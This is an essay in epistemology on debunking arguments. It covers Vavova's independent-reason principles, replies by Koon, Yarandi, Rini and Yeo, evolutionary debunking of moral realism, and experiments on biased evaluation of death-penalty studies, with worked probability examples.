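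### Cohen under different suppositions

Vavova tests her principle on several versions of Cohen's story. In one, Oxford and Harvard have each hired an excellent cook, but one of the cooks likes to cheer academics up by sprinkling antidepressants on their food. The side effects include sleepiness, anxiety and false beliefs that no facts will change. Cohen doesn't know which university got which cook. He can't find out from feeling tired and anxious, since, as Vavova remarks, philosophy has the same side effects. Like the volunteer, he has a 50% chance of being in the worse place, so he must revise his beliefs. He may not manage it, because he can't tell which of them the drug has affected and may no longer respond to facts. The principle allows for this by including the words "so far as she can".

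Without the drugs, the case rests on Cohen's own view, which he kept even after his years at Oxford, that the two universities were equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact about whether the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound, one of them is misleading most of its students, and Cohen has no independent reason to think it is Harvard. Vavova concludes that he must revise his belief here too. To avoid this, he would have to argue that Harvard must be the worse place because the distinction is sound and Harvard would have led him to deny it, which is the same kind of argument the volunteer made about pet therapy.

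Cohen is in a better position in Vavova's hypothetical case where Quine was very charismatic and Ayer "a total bore". Students sometimes accept a view because of a teacher's charisma, and Cohen could reasonably think that this happens more at Harvard. Vavova says that he would then have no good reason to think himself mistaken and could keep his belief. It wouldn't matter if he had learned about the effect of charisma in a psychology course at Oxford, because the course had nothing to do with the distinction or the arguments for it.

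This verdict seems too generous. The principle calls for revision *to the extent* that there is reason for it, and even a smaller bias at Oxford gives some reason. Suppose that 40% of Oxford students are so influenced by their teachers that they will accept the distinction whether it is sound or not, and that the rest get questions like this right four times in five. An Oxford student will then accept the distinction with probability 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.88 if it is sound, and 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.52 if it isn't. Someone who began with no opinion either way, and learned only that one such student had accepted it, should think it sound with probability 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.52), or about 0.63. If no Oxford students were influenced in this way, the figure would be 0.8. This reduction would remain even if the bias at Harvard were far worse.

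The psychology course raises a further difficulty. Suppose Oxford taught its students both the analytic-synthetic distinction and, for reasons unconnected with Quine, a low opinion of Harvard. Cohen's low opinion of Harvard would technically meet the independence condition, and it would protect his belief in the distinction, even though he learned both from the same teachers. Vavova could answer that the principle also applies to his opinion of Harvard. If Harvard teaches an equally low opinion of Oxford, Cohen has evidence of error about that opinion too. But he needs independent grounds for assessing it, and the more Oxford taught him, the fewer he has.

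### The belief at the bottom

The No Independent Reason Principle also implies that Cohen should revise if someone may have drugged him or if the universities are equally good. It probably implies the same in the charismatic Quine case, where he has grounds to suspect Harvard but little reason to think that Oxford got the matter right. The disagreement is sharpest in Vavova's last case, where Cohen's beliefs form an upside-down pyramid. All his other beliefs rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction, which has no further support.

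To assess himself independently, this Cohen would have to set aside the distinction and therefore everything he believes, leaving him nothing with which to judge whether he is likely to be wrong. Under the No Independent Reason Principle, he should revise because he cannot find independent support, even though he could not have found any. Under the Good Independent Reason Principle, he has no independent reason to think himself mistaken, so Vavova says that evidence of an irrelevant influence should not undermine his confidence at all.

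This seems to favor people whose beliefs have been shaped more thoroughly. The ordinary Cohen must revise the one doubtful belief Oxford gave him, but if Oxford had also based all his other beliefs on it, he could keep them all. By the same reasoning, a dictator could make his subjects rational in believing his propaganda by leaving them no other beliefs.

Vavova had already defended this kind of result in 2014, when she argued that evidence is evidence only against a background of other beliefs. Drops of water on her office window are normally evidence of rain, but they wouldn't be if she believed that the college gardener regularly aimed the hose at it. If she had no background beliefs, the drops wouldn't be evidence of anything. The same is true of the news about Oxford and Harvard. If everything Cohen believes depends on the distinction, so does his belief that Harvard exists, and he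 can't set the distinction aside and still rely on the news.

A change to the coin-toss confession supports her here. If your friend says your brain has been in a vat since yesterday, you can still rely on what you knew before then, including that you have this friend and that he builds strange machines. If he says it has been there since birth, then by his own account you have never met him or seen a coin, and it is hard to see why you should accept his odds. His confession therefore gives you less reason to believe in the more thorough deception.

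However, people who have no way to detect their errors can be wrong without having any evidence of it. Vavova partly acknowledges this when she says that her principle does not address global error and that nothing about scepticism follows from it. But the principle covers when one must revise a belief, and it doesn't follow that one may keep a belief in cases it doesn't address. To conclude that Cohen's confidence should survive, one has to add that people may keep any belief they have no independent reason to doubt. That addition may well be right for someone who has forgotten where he learned about Canberra, but it is much less obvious for someone whose standards all came from one source.

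She also defends the general pattern by comparing two people who disagree with you about abortion. Anne shares your other moral and political views, while Clarisse is a psychopath who disagrees with you about every moral matter. Anne's opinion should worry you more, because your common ground with her gives you a basis for judging that she might be right. Vavova infers that evidence of a more pervasive influence should likewise worry you less, and proposes as a rule of thumb that the more beliefs a debunking argument targets, the weaker it is likely to be. The remaining beliefs must be of the right sort to help you assess the targeted ones. Someone who has memorised the phone book has many uncontested beliefs, but she can't use them to find out whether her values are mistaken.

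The rule works well for narrow cases. Studies have found that people judging otherwise identical CVs prefer the ones with stereotypically white names. An employer who learns this can see that she may have made the same mistake, since she already believes that a name is irrelevant to the job. But the comparison with Clarisse is misleading in one way, because her strange opinions are a reason to doubt her, while a pervasive influence on your own opinions is a reason to doubt yourself. If you learn that a careless author wrote one article in your encyclopaedia, you should doubt that article, and if you learn that he wrote all of them, you should doubt them all, provided you heard it from somewhere other than the encyclopaedia. A wider influence gives you less reason for doubt only when it also leaves you unable to recognise it.

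People may lose their independent grounds for checking their beliefs without those beliefs becoming any more trustworthy. Suppose two sects teach their children that the founder was infallible, and one also teaches that nobody should trust memory or eyesight except on the founder's word. Children from both sects learn that hardly anyone raised elsewhere believes in the founder. Those who had the extra lesson could say that they need not revise their beliefs, because all of them rest on the founder's authority and so leave no independent ground for checking them. But it would be very odd if an additional bad lesson made it rational for them to keep their beliefs.

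Vavova could reply that these children's beliefs about what they see rest on seeing, whatever the sect has taught them to say. That seems right, and it makes true pyramids very rare. But in 2014 she also wanted evidence of error to be good by a person's own lights, and by their own lights these children have nothing on which to base a judgment.

### A drug that affects judgments about evidence

*Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) is the closest published reply. It argues against Vavova's related claim that a debunker who also calls beliefs about evidence into question can no longer give anyone a reason to doubt, though it does not discuss the pyramid. Koon imagines Eric, who has just reached conclusions on several hard moral questions. Eric then learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, a drug that distorts all reasoning about what people ought to do or believe but leaves the user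 feeling normal. It does not affect his ability to learn about the drug itself, so he can read the label on the bottle. After thinking it over, Eric suspends judgment on all the moral questions.

This decision seems sensible, but Eric reached it by relying on a view about how to respond to evidence, and the drug distorts such views too. By the reasoning Koon is attacking, Eric should therefore distrust that view, which would leave him no reason to give up his moral conclusions. Koon finds this absurd. He argues that doubt about how to respond to a warning does not cancel the warning, and that Eric should become agnostic about all of these views. Koon accepts the awkward consequence that Eric ought to suspend judgment but can't be confident that he ought to.

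A defender of Vavova might say that Eric has no better reason to suspend judgment than to carry on, because any rule in favour of suspending is as suspect as any other. Christensen could not say what someone should believe after taking a drug that damages responses to warnings about drugs, and Eric's case is nearly the same. But a friend who hadn't taken Stopsucarin would have no trouble advising him. This suggests that evidence can count against a person's beliefs even when he can no longer work out that it does. If so, lacking independent ground does not always entitle a person to keep his beliefs.

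The example does not settle what the Cohen of the pyramid should do, because Eric still has his eyesight, his memory and a readable label, and Cohen has nothing comparable. Vavova seems right that in this extreme case Cohen could not make any revision for a reason. But people whose upbringing shaped their standards are much more like Eric. Someone from a closed community can still count, and can still notice that children in other communities grow up just as sure of different things. She can use these abilities to challenge much of what her community taught her, including some of what it taught her about evidence.

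### When to look further

Many real cases are less clear than Primed, because nobody has run an experiment and reported a percentage. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that philosophers have asked too narrow a question about such cases. They ask whether learning of an influence obliges a person to drop her belief, but learning of it may instead give her a reason to investigate.

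Yarandi gives the example of Silvia, a historian of medicine who considers herself apolitical but whose parent was a prominent communist. Her research group finds confidential documents showing that the Soviets contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. Her friend Sarah, who hasn't read the documents, says that Silvia shouldn't trust her judgment of them because she grew up in a communist household. Silvia's upbringing could have biased her, but Sarah's remark gives her no idea whether it did or by how much. The remark seems plausible enough that she shouldn't ignore it, but it doesn't seem to be a strong enough reason to drop her conclusion.

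In a second example, Jane concludes after two months in a library that Catherine the Great sang Homer in the bath. She then hears that someone has put forged documents in one of the city's more than eight hundred libraries. The chance that it was her library is about one in eight hundred, so she needn't give up her conclusion, but the news is a good reason to telephone the library. If the librarian says that forgeries had replaced more than nine-tenths of its historical documents before Jane began her research, Jane must give up her conclusion.

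Yarandi thinks such reasons make an inquiry advisable but not required. Jane becomes a more trustworthy source if she calls, but she may say she has lost interest in Catherine, and nobody can fault her beliefs given the evidence she has. That is fair enough if she drops the subject, but if she keeps telling people about the baths and won't make a two-minute call, they might reasonably trust her less. Yarandi allows that Jane's job as a researcher could require more of her, but would not count this as a requirement of rational belief.

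The proposal conflicts with Vavova's principle less than it may seem to. Yarandi writes mostly about keeping or dropping a belief, while Vavova's principle concerns degrees of confidence. Jane can become very slightly less confident, keep her belief, and still make the call because calling takes so little effort. The proposal also adds something for people who have no idea how large an influence was. They cannot revise "accordingly" until they know more, but they can try to find out.

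Yarandi suggests that Silvia could look for a better description of the influence, perhaps by taking psychological tests of how she judges matters involving communists. She could also search for more documents, or show the evidence to people who didn't grow up as she did and see whether it convinces them. More documents are of limited use if her upbringing affects how she reads them, just as further checks of her own did little for Ruth. Yarandi's astronomer Dan, who began with a bias against his father's belief that the sun goes round the earth, has so much evidence by the time he finishes his doctorate that the bias no longer matters. But his bias was mild, and astronomers who never met his father agree with him.

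Asking other readers therefore seems the most promising option, provided they are neutral. Cohen could have asked philosophers trained at neither Oxford nor Harvard what they thought of Quine's arguments. To check that they were neutral, he would have had to find out who had taught them and where those teachers had studied.

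## 2016 to 2026: What remains to check with when a whole subject is suspect

In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini argued that the search for a neutral judge never ends when people try to find out which of their moral judgments to trust. A psychologist may discover what causes a judgment, but somebody must still decide whether that cause is a bad influence. That decision is also a moral judgment with its own causes, and somebody must decide whether those are bad.

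### Rini's regress

Rini gives an example in *Moral Disturbances*, an interview with Richard Marshall. Suppose brain scans link a moral judgment to emotion, and someone concludes that the judgment is distorted. To defend the claim that emotion distorts moral thinking, he needs cases in which he already knows the right answer and can see that emotion led people away from it. But one can then ask what made him sure of those answers. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw this kind of regress in arguments against all moral judgments, though he thought psychology might still discredit particular ones. Rini thinks arguments against particular judgments are just as vulnerable to the regress.

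Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, tests the regress on an experiment by Liao and colleagues. Participants read about a runaway trolley heading for five people. Pressing a button would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. The side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still hit the five if that person weren't in the way. Participants' verdicts on pressing the button varied with whether they had read another trolley case first. This seems to show that the verdicts are a poor guide to what is right, since reading order can't change what is permissible. Rini replies that people know this fact about reading order only by generalising from particular moral judgments. They find it absurd, for example, that breaking a promise could be wrong when they read about it first and fine when they read about it second. Those judgments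 might have the same fault, so they need checking too.

The reason the order made a difference matters because, as Demaree-Cotton points out in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, a belief can depend on an irrelevant factor without coming from a defective process. A woman may know that a certain mushroom is poisonous only because a botanist she happened to sit next to on a train told her. Her belief depends on where she sat, but nothing is wrong with how she learned it. Readers might likewise have learned something from the first trolley case, though Yeo assumes for the sake of argument that they did not.

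On that assumption, Yeo thinks the debunker can stop the regress. People may know that reading order is irrelevant from understanding what a moral question is, not from surveying their verdicts. They reject outright verdicts that change with the order, rather than weighing them as counterexamples.

Yeo also changes an analogy of Rini's. Rini says that to test whether a cat can recognise spiders, we have to know which things are spiders. In Yeo's version, a spider is in either a red box or a green box, a dust ball is in the other, and only the cat can see inside. The cat pounces on whatever it takes to be a spider, and over many trials it chooses each box half the time. If the contents never moved, the cat was right only half the time, and we know this without knowing where the spider is.

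The debunker can also test the judgments she relies on. Wiegmann and colleagues found that verdicts on pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley do not change with the order in which the cases are presented, so she could use those. These verdicts might still have some other fault, but Yeo thinks that asking her to rule out every fault is just general scepticism again.

Yeo then works out how much damage the regress would do if it did arise. Suppose new evidence makes the claim about reading order more credible by 0.1. This lowers the credibility of the verdicts on the looped track by a share *D* of that amount. Because the judgments that support the claim resemble those verdicts, they lose a share *S* of what the verdicts lost, and the claim then loses a share *B* of that. What remains is

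0.1 − (0.1 × *D* × *S* × *B*).

If *D* is 0.5, *S* is 0.7 and *B* is 1, the claim's gain falls from 0.1 to 0.065. But a less credible claim does less damage to the verdicts, so the next round restores some of the loss. The gain settles at the value *x* that satisfies *x* = 0.1 − *DSBx*, which is about 0.074 here. Even if all three shares are 1, *x* is 0.05. On this simple model, then, an argument that casts doubt on its own support loses at most half its effect.

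Yeo's replies work best for faults that show up in the pattern of a person's answers. They work less well for emotion, because the same pattern would appear whether emotion distorted moral judgment or, as FitzPatrick thinks, sometimes put people in touch with moral facts. Rini allows that someone who already wants to keep emotion out of his decisions can use brain scans to do so. But that person has no argument against someone who never shared the ideal.

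### Vavova's dilemma

*Debunking Arguments*, a lecture from a 2025–26 moral psychology course, quotes Rini's concession that her regress does not arise for one form of global debunking, which targets all moral judgments at once. Vavova argued in 2021 that global arguments face a different problem.

The argument leaves beliefs about predators intact because the true ones are mostly also adaptive, meaning they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The debunker therefore needs a further premise to cast doubt on morality. Vavova calls this premise Gap, and it says that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones. Nearly everyone accepts Gap. For example, having as many babies as possible may spread one's genes, but few people think it is a duty. Antirealists can accept Gap too, so Vavova concludes that the argument is a problem for more than value realism.

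She then asks whether people may rely on any moral beliefs when they answer the debunker. If they may, they can give a third-factor reply, in which some third thing connects evolution to moral truth. In Enoch's version the third factor is survival, which evolution favours and he takes to be good. Knut Skarsaune starts from the badness of pain, and Erik Wielenberg from the assumption that creatures like us have rights. A person can use a few such beliefs to look for mistakes in the rest. These replies don't claim that moral facts explain moral beliefs or the reverse. Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, call this approach the dominant response, though they oppose it.

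The obvious objection is that such replies assume what the debunker has questioned, like Vavova's colour-blind man, who assures his optometrist that he can just tell what colour things are. Vavova leaves open whether the objection succeeds and asks what follows if people may assume nothing about morality. Then, for all they know, morality could be about anything, including throwing oneself off cliffs, and nobody is entitled to accept Gap. Someone given two sealed boxes and told nothing about their contents can't say how likely they are to contain the same sort of thing. Similarly, a person with no idea what morality requires can't tell whether evolution led her away from it.

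Vavova concludes that a person has no stable position from which to judge that she is hopeless at morality, because she knows either enough about it to correct herself or too little to tell that she is wrong. Vavova adds that this does not show that our moral beliefs are true.

Even under the first possibility, a few secure beliefs may not be enough to correct many others. Suppose a walker distrusts an old map but is certain where the church is. If everything on the map is off by the same distance in the same direction, she can use the church to correct it all. But if the surveyor guessed the position of each farm separately, the church won't help her find the farms. Similarly, knowing that pain is bad may not help us much in judging how much more a parent owes her own child than a stranger's.

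Katzke replies to the second possibility that the debunker does not have to believe Gap, but only has to show that realists believe it and that it undermines their position. A realist who accepts Gap must then admit that evolution misled her, and one who rejects it must say that morality is only about reproductive success. This is a legitimate way to argue, since one can show that a view is unstable without holding it. But if the debunker may borrow the realist's belief that morality is about more than reproduction, the realist can surely use her own belief that pain is bad and go back to correcting herself.

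*The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) challenges Vavova further with a story. In the year 2988, humans meet aliens who are almost exactly like them, except that they never enter certain huge regions of their planet. The aliens say they stay out because the regions are forbidden, as anyone can tell. The visiting scientists work out that these regions once held radioactive thorium, which has since decayed into lead. The radiation would have caused mutations in the ancestors' eggs and sperm, so selection favoured an urge to stay away, which their descendants experience as an obligation. Koon thinks that once the aliens learn this, they are no longer justified in believing that the regions are forbidden.

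It is hard to disagree. An alien could give the scientists two replies of the same form as those realists give Street, but neither is at all convincing. She could say that staying out of these regions is right, and that selection led her ancestors to this moral truth by making them stay out. If the scientists told her to assume nothing about what is forbidden, she could ask how they knew that the thorium wasn't in exactly the forbidden places.

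Vavova could answer that the aliens still have plenty of other moral beliefs to check against. Their ethics is otherwise like ours, and presumably nothing in it about harm or fairness explains why an empty forest should be off limits. The discovery removes one odd belief from a large set that doesn't depend on it. If that is why the story is convincing, it supports debunking part of a subject but gives much less support for debunking all of it.

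### The hat and the roulette wheel

Vavova considers an example that seems to refute her. Someone who knows nothing about American politics tries to find out who the nineteenth president was by drawing a name from a hat containing the names of all 45 presidents. Her chance of being right is 1 in 45, so she can apparently tell that her method is bad without knowing anything about the presidents.

Vavova replies that the person does know that no magnet draws her hand to the right slip, and that what happens in a hat doesn't determine who was president. A debunker who compares evolution to the hat has to show that evolution is likewise unconnected with moral truth. According to Vavova, the debunker can't do this without saying something about what the moral truths are like.

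Koon disagrees. His own debunking argument has four premises:

1. We have good reason to think that selection shaped our moral instincts mainly for purposes other than producing true moral beliefs. (He thinks the main purpose was cooperation.)
2. If so, and if moral realism is true, then the balance of independent evidence suggests that our moral beliefs are unreliable, unless a faculty with a less dubious history can confirm them.
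3. No such faculty can confirm them.
4. If the balance of independent evidence suggests that our moral beliefs are unreliable, they lose their justification.

It follows that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified. Koon expects most people to give up realism rather than accept this.

He takes Vavova to assume that we can't show that our beliefs about a subject are unreliable without knowing or assuming something about that subject, and he offers several counterexamples. Madeleine, a child, hears the words "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she would be good at detecting such fields, and her father says no. She now has good reason to distrust any hunch she has about them, though she doesn't know what they are. Marcus discovers that all his beliefs about these fields come from a chip that swindlers put in his brain. He should also stop trusting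 those beliefs, and he doesn't need to learn anything about the fields first.

Madeleine relies on someone she takes to be better informed, and nobody can fill that role for the whole of morality. Marcus's case is more useful to Koon. One could object that the swindlers may have implanted true beliefs by chance. Koon answers that Marcus can leave this possibility open without giving it more weight than any other. But Marcus still has to divide his confidence among the possibilities. Vavova thinks arguments of this kind depend on the disputed principle that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when one has no reason to favour any.

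Koon's roulette case partly avoids that difficulty, because the wheel supplies the probabilities. Suppose each pocket of the wheel stands for a different set of beliefs about a subject, and the sets largely contradict one another. Most of the sets must then contain many false beliefs, whatever the truth is. Someone who got her beliefs from a fair spin can conclude that they are probably unreliable.

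Koon thinks evolution is like the wheel because small initial differences can lead to very different results. He says chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and dominated by males, while bonobos are more peaceful and led by coalitions of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent to the south, where bonobos evolved. If a few thousand gorillas could matter so much, a slightly different past might have given humans a very different morality.

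Each side is partly right about how neutral these cases are. If every slip in the hat is equally likely to be drawn and the draw is unconnected with the facts, the chance of picking the right name is 1 in 45, whoever the nineteenth president was. So Vavova is right that the person must know that the draw is unconnected with the facts, but the person doesn't need a view about which name is correct.

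A realist can hardly deny a similar independence in ethics, since she holds that moral truths don't depend on what creatures happen to value. Vavova counts this as a formal assumption, which even the strictest debunker may use. Now imagine a wheel with a hundred equally likely pockets, each standing for a way human morality could have evolved. Whether it can show that a belief is unreliable depends on how the pockets divide on the question:

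| Question | Pockets that answer yes | Chance of being right if yes is true | Chance of being right if no is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a stranger's need count as much as a friend's? | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Is one's own pain bad? | 95 | 95% | 5% |

The wheel is no better than a coin toss on the question about strangers, whichever answer is true, and one can see this without any moral view. Koon is right about questions like that. But the wheel is either very reliable or very unreliable on the question about pain, and Vavova is right that nobody can say which without a view about whether pain is bad.

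Koon admits in a note that a few instincts, such as those about one's own pain and a mother's feeling for her children, probably did not depend on accidents of evolution, because selection favours them in almost any conditions. But third-factor replies usually start from beliefs like these, so the roulette argument gives no reason to doubt some of the beliefs that realists most want to use. Koon's only argument against those beliefs is his other one, that selection had a purpose other than truth, and that argument seems to need something like Gap.

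Even for the other beliefs, the comparison depends on several assumptions. Nobody knows how the pockets divide, and the behaviour of apes is only indirect evidence of what differently evolved humans would have believed. Those humans would also have to disagree with us about the same thing. A realist might say instead that a creature's duties depend partly on its nature, as its proper diet does, so bonobo-like and chimpanzee-like people could both be right about their own duties. Koon calls an extreme view of this kind biological relativism and says that most people would reject it, but even on a moderate version, the different sets of beliefs would contradict each other less than they seem to.

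### Whether debunking undermines its own rules

Vavova, Berker, Arnon Levy and Yair Levy have all raised a further objection, that the debunkers' argument undermines itself. It relies on principles about evidence, such as Koon's fourth premise, and evolution presumably shaped our sense of what counts as good evidence too. If the argument discredits moral beliefs, it should discredit its own principles as well.

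Koon replies that scientists know far less about how standards of evidence evolved than about how morality did, but he prefers not to rely on this point because either of two plausible accounts would revive the charge. Selection may have favoured certain standards because they gave our ancestors true beliefs about their surroundings, or because they helped members of a tribe to agree. In either case, selection did not favour them for producing true beliefs about what is a good reason for what.

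Koon's main reply is that moral beliefs don't regain their justification when the principles are undermined. He takes the case of Eric, who had taken Stopsucarin, to show this. Suppose the author of a guidebook writes on the last page that he has never visited the town. If that is true, the whole book is unreliable, including the last page. A reader who notices this would still be foolish to trust the restaurant tips again. Koon suggests that facts about evolution may undermine moral beliefs in a similar way, even if nobody is entitled to accept the argument that explains why.

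He adds that the charge of inconsistency applies only to a debunker who is a realist about reasons for belief. Street is not, and other antirealists can say that we know about epistemic standards because they come from our own minds and practices. Even someone who thinks that all claims about what people ought to do or believe are false can use the argument, by showing that our norms conflict. We would expect such conflicts if selection shaped those norms but did not favor consistency among them.

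Koon accepts that this defence has an unwelcome consequence. Realism about morality and realism about reasons for belief are probably either both true or both false, so a successful debunker may have to deny that anything is a good reason for belief independently of human attitudes and practices. Some readers will be more confident that such independent reasons exist than that Koon's four premises are all true. They can reasonably reverse his argument, as Nagel did with Street's, and conclude that one of the premises is false.

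### Doubting some moral beliefs and keeping others

Much debunking in ethics is selective, rejecting some moral beliefs while relying on others. The best-known example is Peter Singer's. Most people think it is wrong to push a heavy man off a bridge to save five others from a trolley, though many would pull a switch that kills one person to save five. Singer suggested in 2005 that our ancestors could hurt one another only at close range, so evolution gave us a strong reaction against pushing but none against pulling a switch. He dismisses that reaction but keeps the thought that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, which he doesn't think evolution explains. The argument supports utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

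Critics say that he can't limit his argument to the judgments he rejects. Guy Kahane points out that utilitarians have to believe that pain is bad, and evolution explains that belief at least as easily as it explains the dislike of pushing. Kahane and Vavova also argue that concern for strangers may be a reasoned extension of concern for relatives, so if evolution contaminated concern for relatives, it contaminated concern for strangers too. Folke Tersman adds that impartial concern may come from Christianity, and that people can invent a debunking story for almost any moral judgment.

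Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, answers that these critics demand too much. A selective debunker needs good reason to think that the beliefs she rejects came from an unreliable source. She can keep her other beliefs without showing that their source is reliable, as long as she has no good reason to think it unreliable. Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle implies the same. On this view, Rini's regress never starts, and Tersman's possible stories give the debunker no reason to abandon the beliefs she keeps unless there is evidence for one of them.

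Cosker-Rowland's main example is the view that a person has reason to do something only if it would serve one of her desires or aims. On this view, if classical music doesn't interest you, none of your friends are going and nothing else you care about is at stake, you have no reason to go to a concert. Philosophers have reached this view by considering, among other things, what it means to offer someone a reason when advising her. Such reflections would hardly have helped our ancestors have more children, so there is no good reason to attribute them to evolution.

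This answers Rini, but it makes the beliefs one keeps rather too easy to protect. Few people have investigated why some philosophers think as they do about reasons. We are more likely to know of a bad influence on a belief that psychologists have studied for decades than on one that nobody has examined, but that doesn't make the unexamined belief more trustworthy. Yarandi's advice seems right that a person may keep the unexamined belief for now but has some reason to look into where it came from. Yeo's debunker is in a better position, because researchers looked for order effects in verdicts about pushing and did not find them.

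Selective debunking is most convincing when a person already accepts the standard that her judgments violate. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* discusses experiments in which people of various racial and ethnic backgrounds associated negative words more easily with African American faces than with white faces. Someone who thinks race has no bearing on a stranger's trustworthiness can take this finding as a reason to distrust some of her first impressions. Rini agrees that such a discovery should disturb an egalitarian.

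It would not persuade someone who thought race relevant, so Rini considers debunking a poor way to settle disagreements. The 2025–26 lecturer goes further and gives up on debunking. He says he does not know which factors are morally relevant and wants an argument that doesn't depend on knowing. He also complains that the arguments of Street, Singer and their critics use hardly any discoveries in moral psychology, so Darwin could have assessed them as well as anyone can today.

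### When events can correct a belief

Korman's *Debunking arguments* lists many other subjects in which such arguments arise, including colour, free will, mathematics, religion and time. The point about the roulette wheel applies to all of them. If an influence could as easily have given someone the opposite belief, and has no connection with the truth, she has reason to doubt the belief. If it would have given nearly everyone the same belief, she needs some other way to tell whether the belief is true. Observation provides one in many subjects, though not in most of philosophy.

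The person who drew a name from the hat can look up the nineteenth president. Observation can also correct moral judgments that depend on ordinary facts. Yeo describes an argument by Elizabeth O'Neill that sympathy is a poor guide to who is in pain. People attribute less pain to members of other groups than to their own, and some have taken risks to protect robots. If someone thinks it wrong to step on insects because it hurts them, she may learn from research that it doesn't, but she won't learn from it whether pain matters.

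Forecasts are easier to correct. Suppose one school of engineers teaches that a river has a 20% chance of flooding its town in any given year, and another teaches that the chance is 2%. An engineer from the first school is 90% confident that her teachers are right and 10% confident that the other school is. Ten years pass without a flood. The chance of this is about 11% if her school is right and 82% if the other is, so her confidence in her school should fall to about 54%. After twenty years without a flood, it should be about 13%. Whether the river floods doesn't depend on what either school teaches, so she can make this correction without finding out how her teachers influenced her or consulting a neutral colleague.

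The correction works because both schools agree on what counts as a flood and on how to learn from a dry year. If the first school also taught that dry years only make a flood more likely, its students would take the same twenty years as support. The correction can also come too late, because the town may have to decide this year whether to build a flood wall, before anyone can tell from the river which school is right.

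## Experiments since 1979 on noticing and correcting one's own bias

When events will not settle a question in time, a person has to rely on her own examination of the arguments. If she gives the merits reply, she usually assumes that she would have noticed anything that skewed it. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, and philosophers have begun to use their results. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) starts from the way people dismiss those who disagree with them. Hilary Putnam, for example, talked at length about politics with his colleague Robert Nozick, and when they still disagreed, concluded that Nozick's emotions kept him from perceiving certain things. Anyone who reasons like this has to be fairly sure that she is not the biased one.

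Ballantyne thinks the research should make a person less sure of her own judgment, much as the altitude should make Elga's pilot less sure that she has enough fuel. He treats the findings as higher-order evidence, so someone who knows about them needs a reason to think she is an exception, and the fact that her arguments still look good to her is not enough. Thomas Kelly discusses the same research in his book *Bias* (2022), which describes a bias as a systematic departure from a norm such as accuracy. On this account, people also have an innocent reason for finding more bias in others, because someone who believes her view is true has to think that people who keep leaning the other way are departing from the truth.

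In *The bias paradox*, Mugg and Khalidi raise the problem of epistemic circularity for human rationality as a whole. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by changing something that should make no difference and seeing whether people's judgments change too.

### Supporters and opponents of the death penalty

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published what became the standard experiment on how people judge unwelcome evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm opinions on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students rated how well conducted and how convincing each study was.

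In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, the political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018) put 118 people through the same procedure as part of an online experiment. Their appendix shows that ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Zero is neutral, and the 1979 scale ran from −8 to 8.

| Study read | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
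|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Death penalty does not deter murder | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The students in 1979 also reported how their opinions changed during the experiment. After seeing only the results, both groups said they had moved in the direction of the evidence. Supporters moved 1.3 points towards the death penalty after the favourable result and 0.7 away from it after the unfavourable one. Opponents moved 0.4 towards it and 0.9 away. The students then read each study's methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. After that, supporters reported more support for the death penalty whichever study they had read, and opponents reported less. This is a problem for the merits reply, because checking an argument directly consists largely of reading the details and weighing the objections. The replication shows the change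 less clearly, because its opponents already resisted the favourable result before they saw any details.

Lord and his colleagues' conclusion that mixed evidence drives people further apart has held up less well than the ratings. The students only reported how much they thought their opinions had changed, and the experiment had no comparison group that read something else. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found opinions on capital punishment moving apart when the study relied on such reports. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found this polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call real polarization infrequent.

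Guess and Coppock added the missing comparison by randomly assigning people different mixtures of studies favourable and unfavourable to the death penalty. The corrected figures in their *Errata* cover 686 participants. Replacing two unfavourable studies with two favourable ones would move supporters an estimated 0.68 points towards the death penalty on a seven-point scale, and opponents 0.23 points in the same direction. The effects on opponents were too small to distinguish from zero. Guess and Coppock also found no backlash in experiments on gun control, with 2,122 people, and the minimum wage, with 1,169. They point out that some people could still have reacted against the evidence without this showing in the averages.

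### Bias or different priors

Even the lopsided ratings may not show bias. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that experiments of this kind usually cannot separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe, because people on opposite sides of politics differ in both. Someone with good reason to think that a drug works may reasonably suspect a mistake in a study that found no effect, even if she has no wish for it to work.

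A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose that half of all studies of deterrence are sound and report the truth, and that the other half are flawed and report either result equally often. A supporter of the death penalty is 80% confident that it deters murder. If she reads a study that agrees with her, the probability that it is sound is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62.

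If the study disagrees with her, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29.

An opponent who is 20% confident of deterrence gets the same figures with the two studies swapped. Each person rates the study they agree with more than twice as highly as the other, and neither has made a mistake. They also have no reason to move further apart, because the favourable study raises the supporter's confidence from 80% to 92% and the unfavourable one brings it back to 80%. The experiments found roughly this when researchers measured people's opinions directly.

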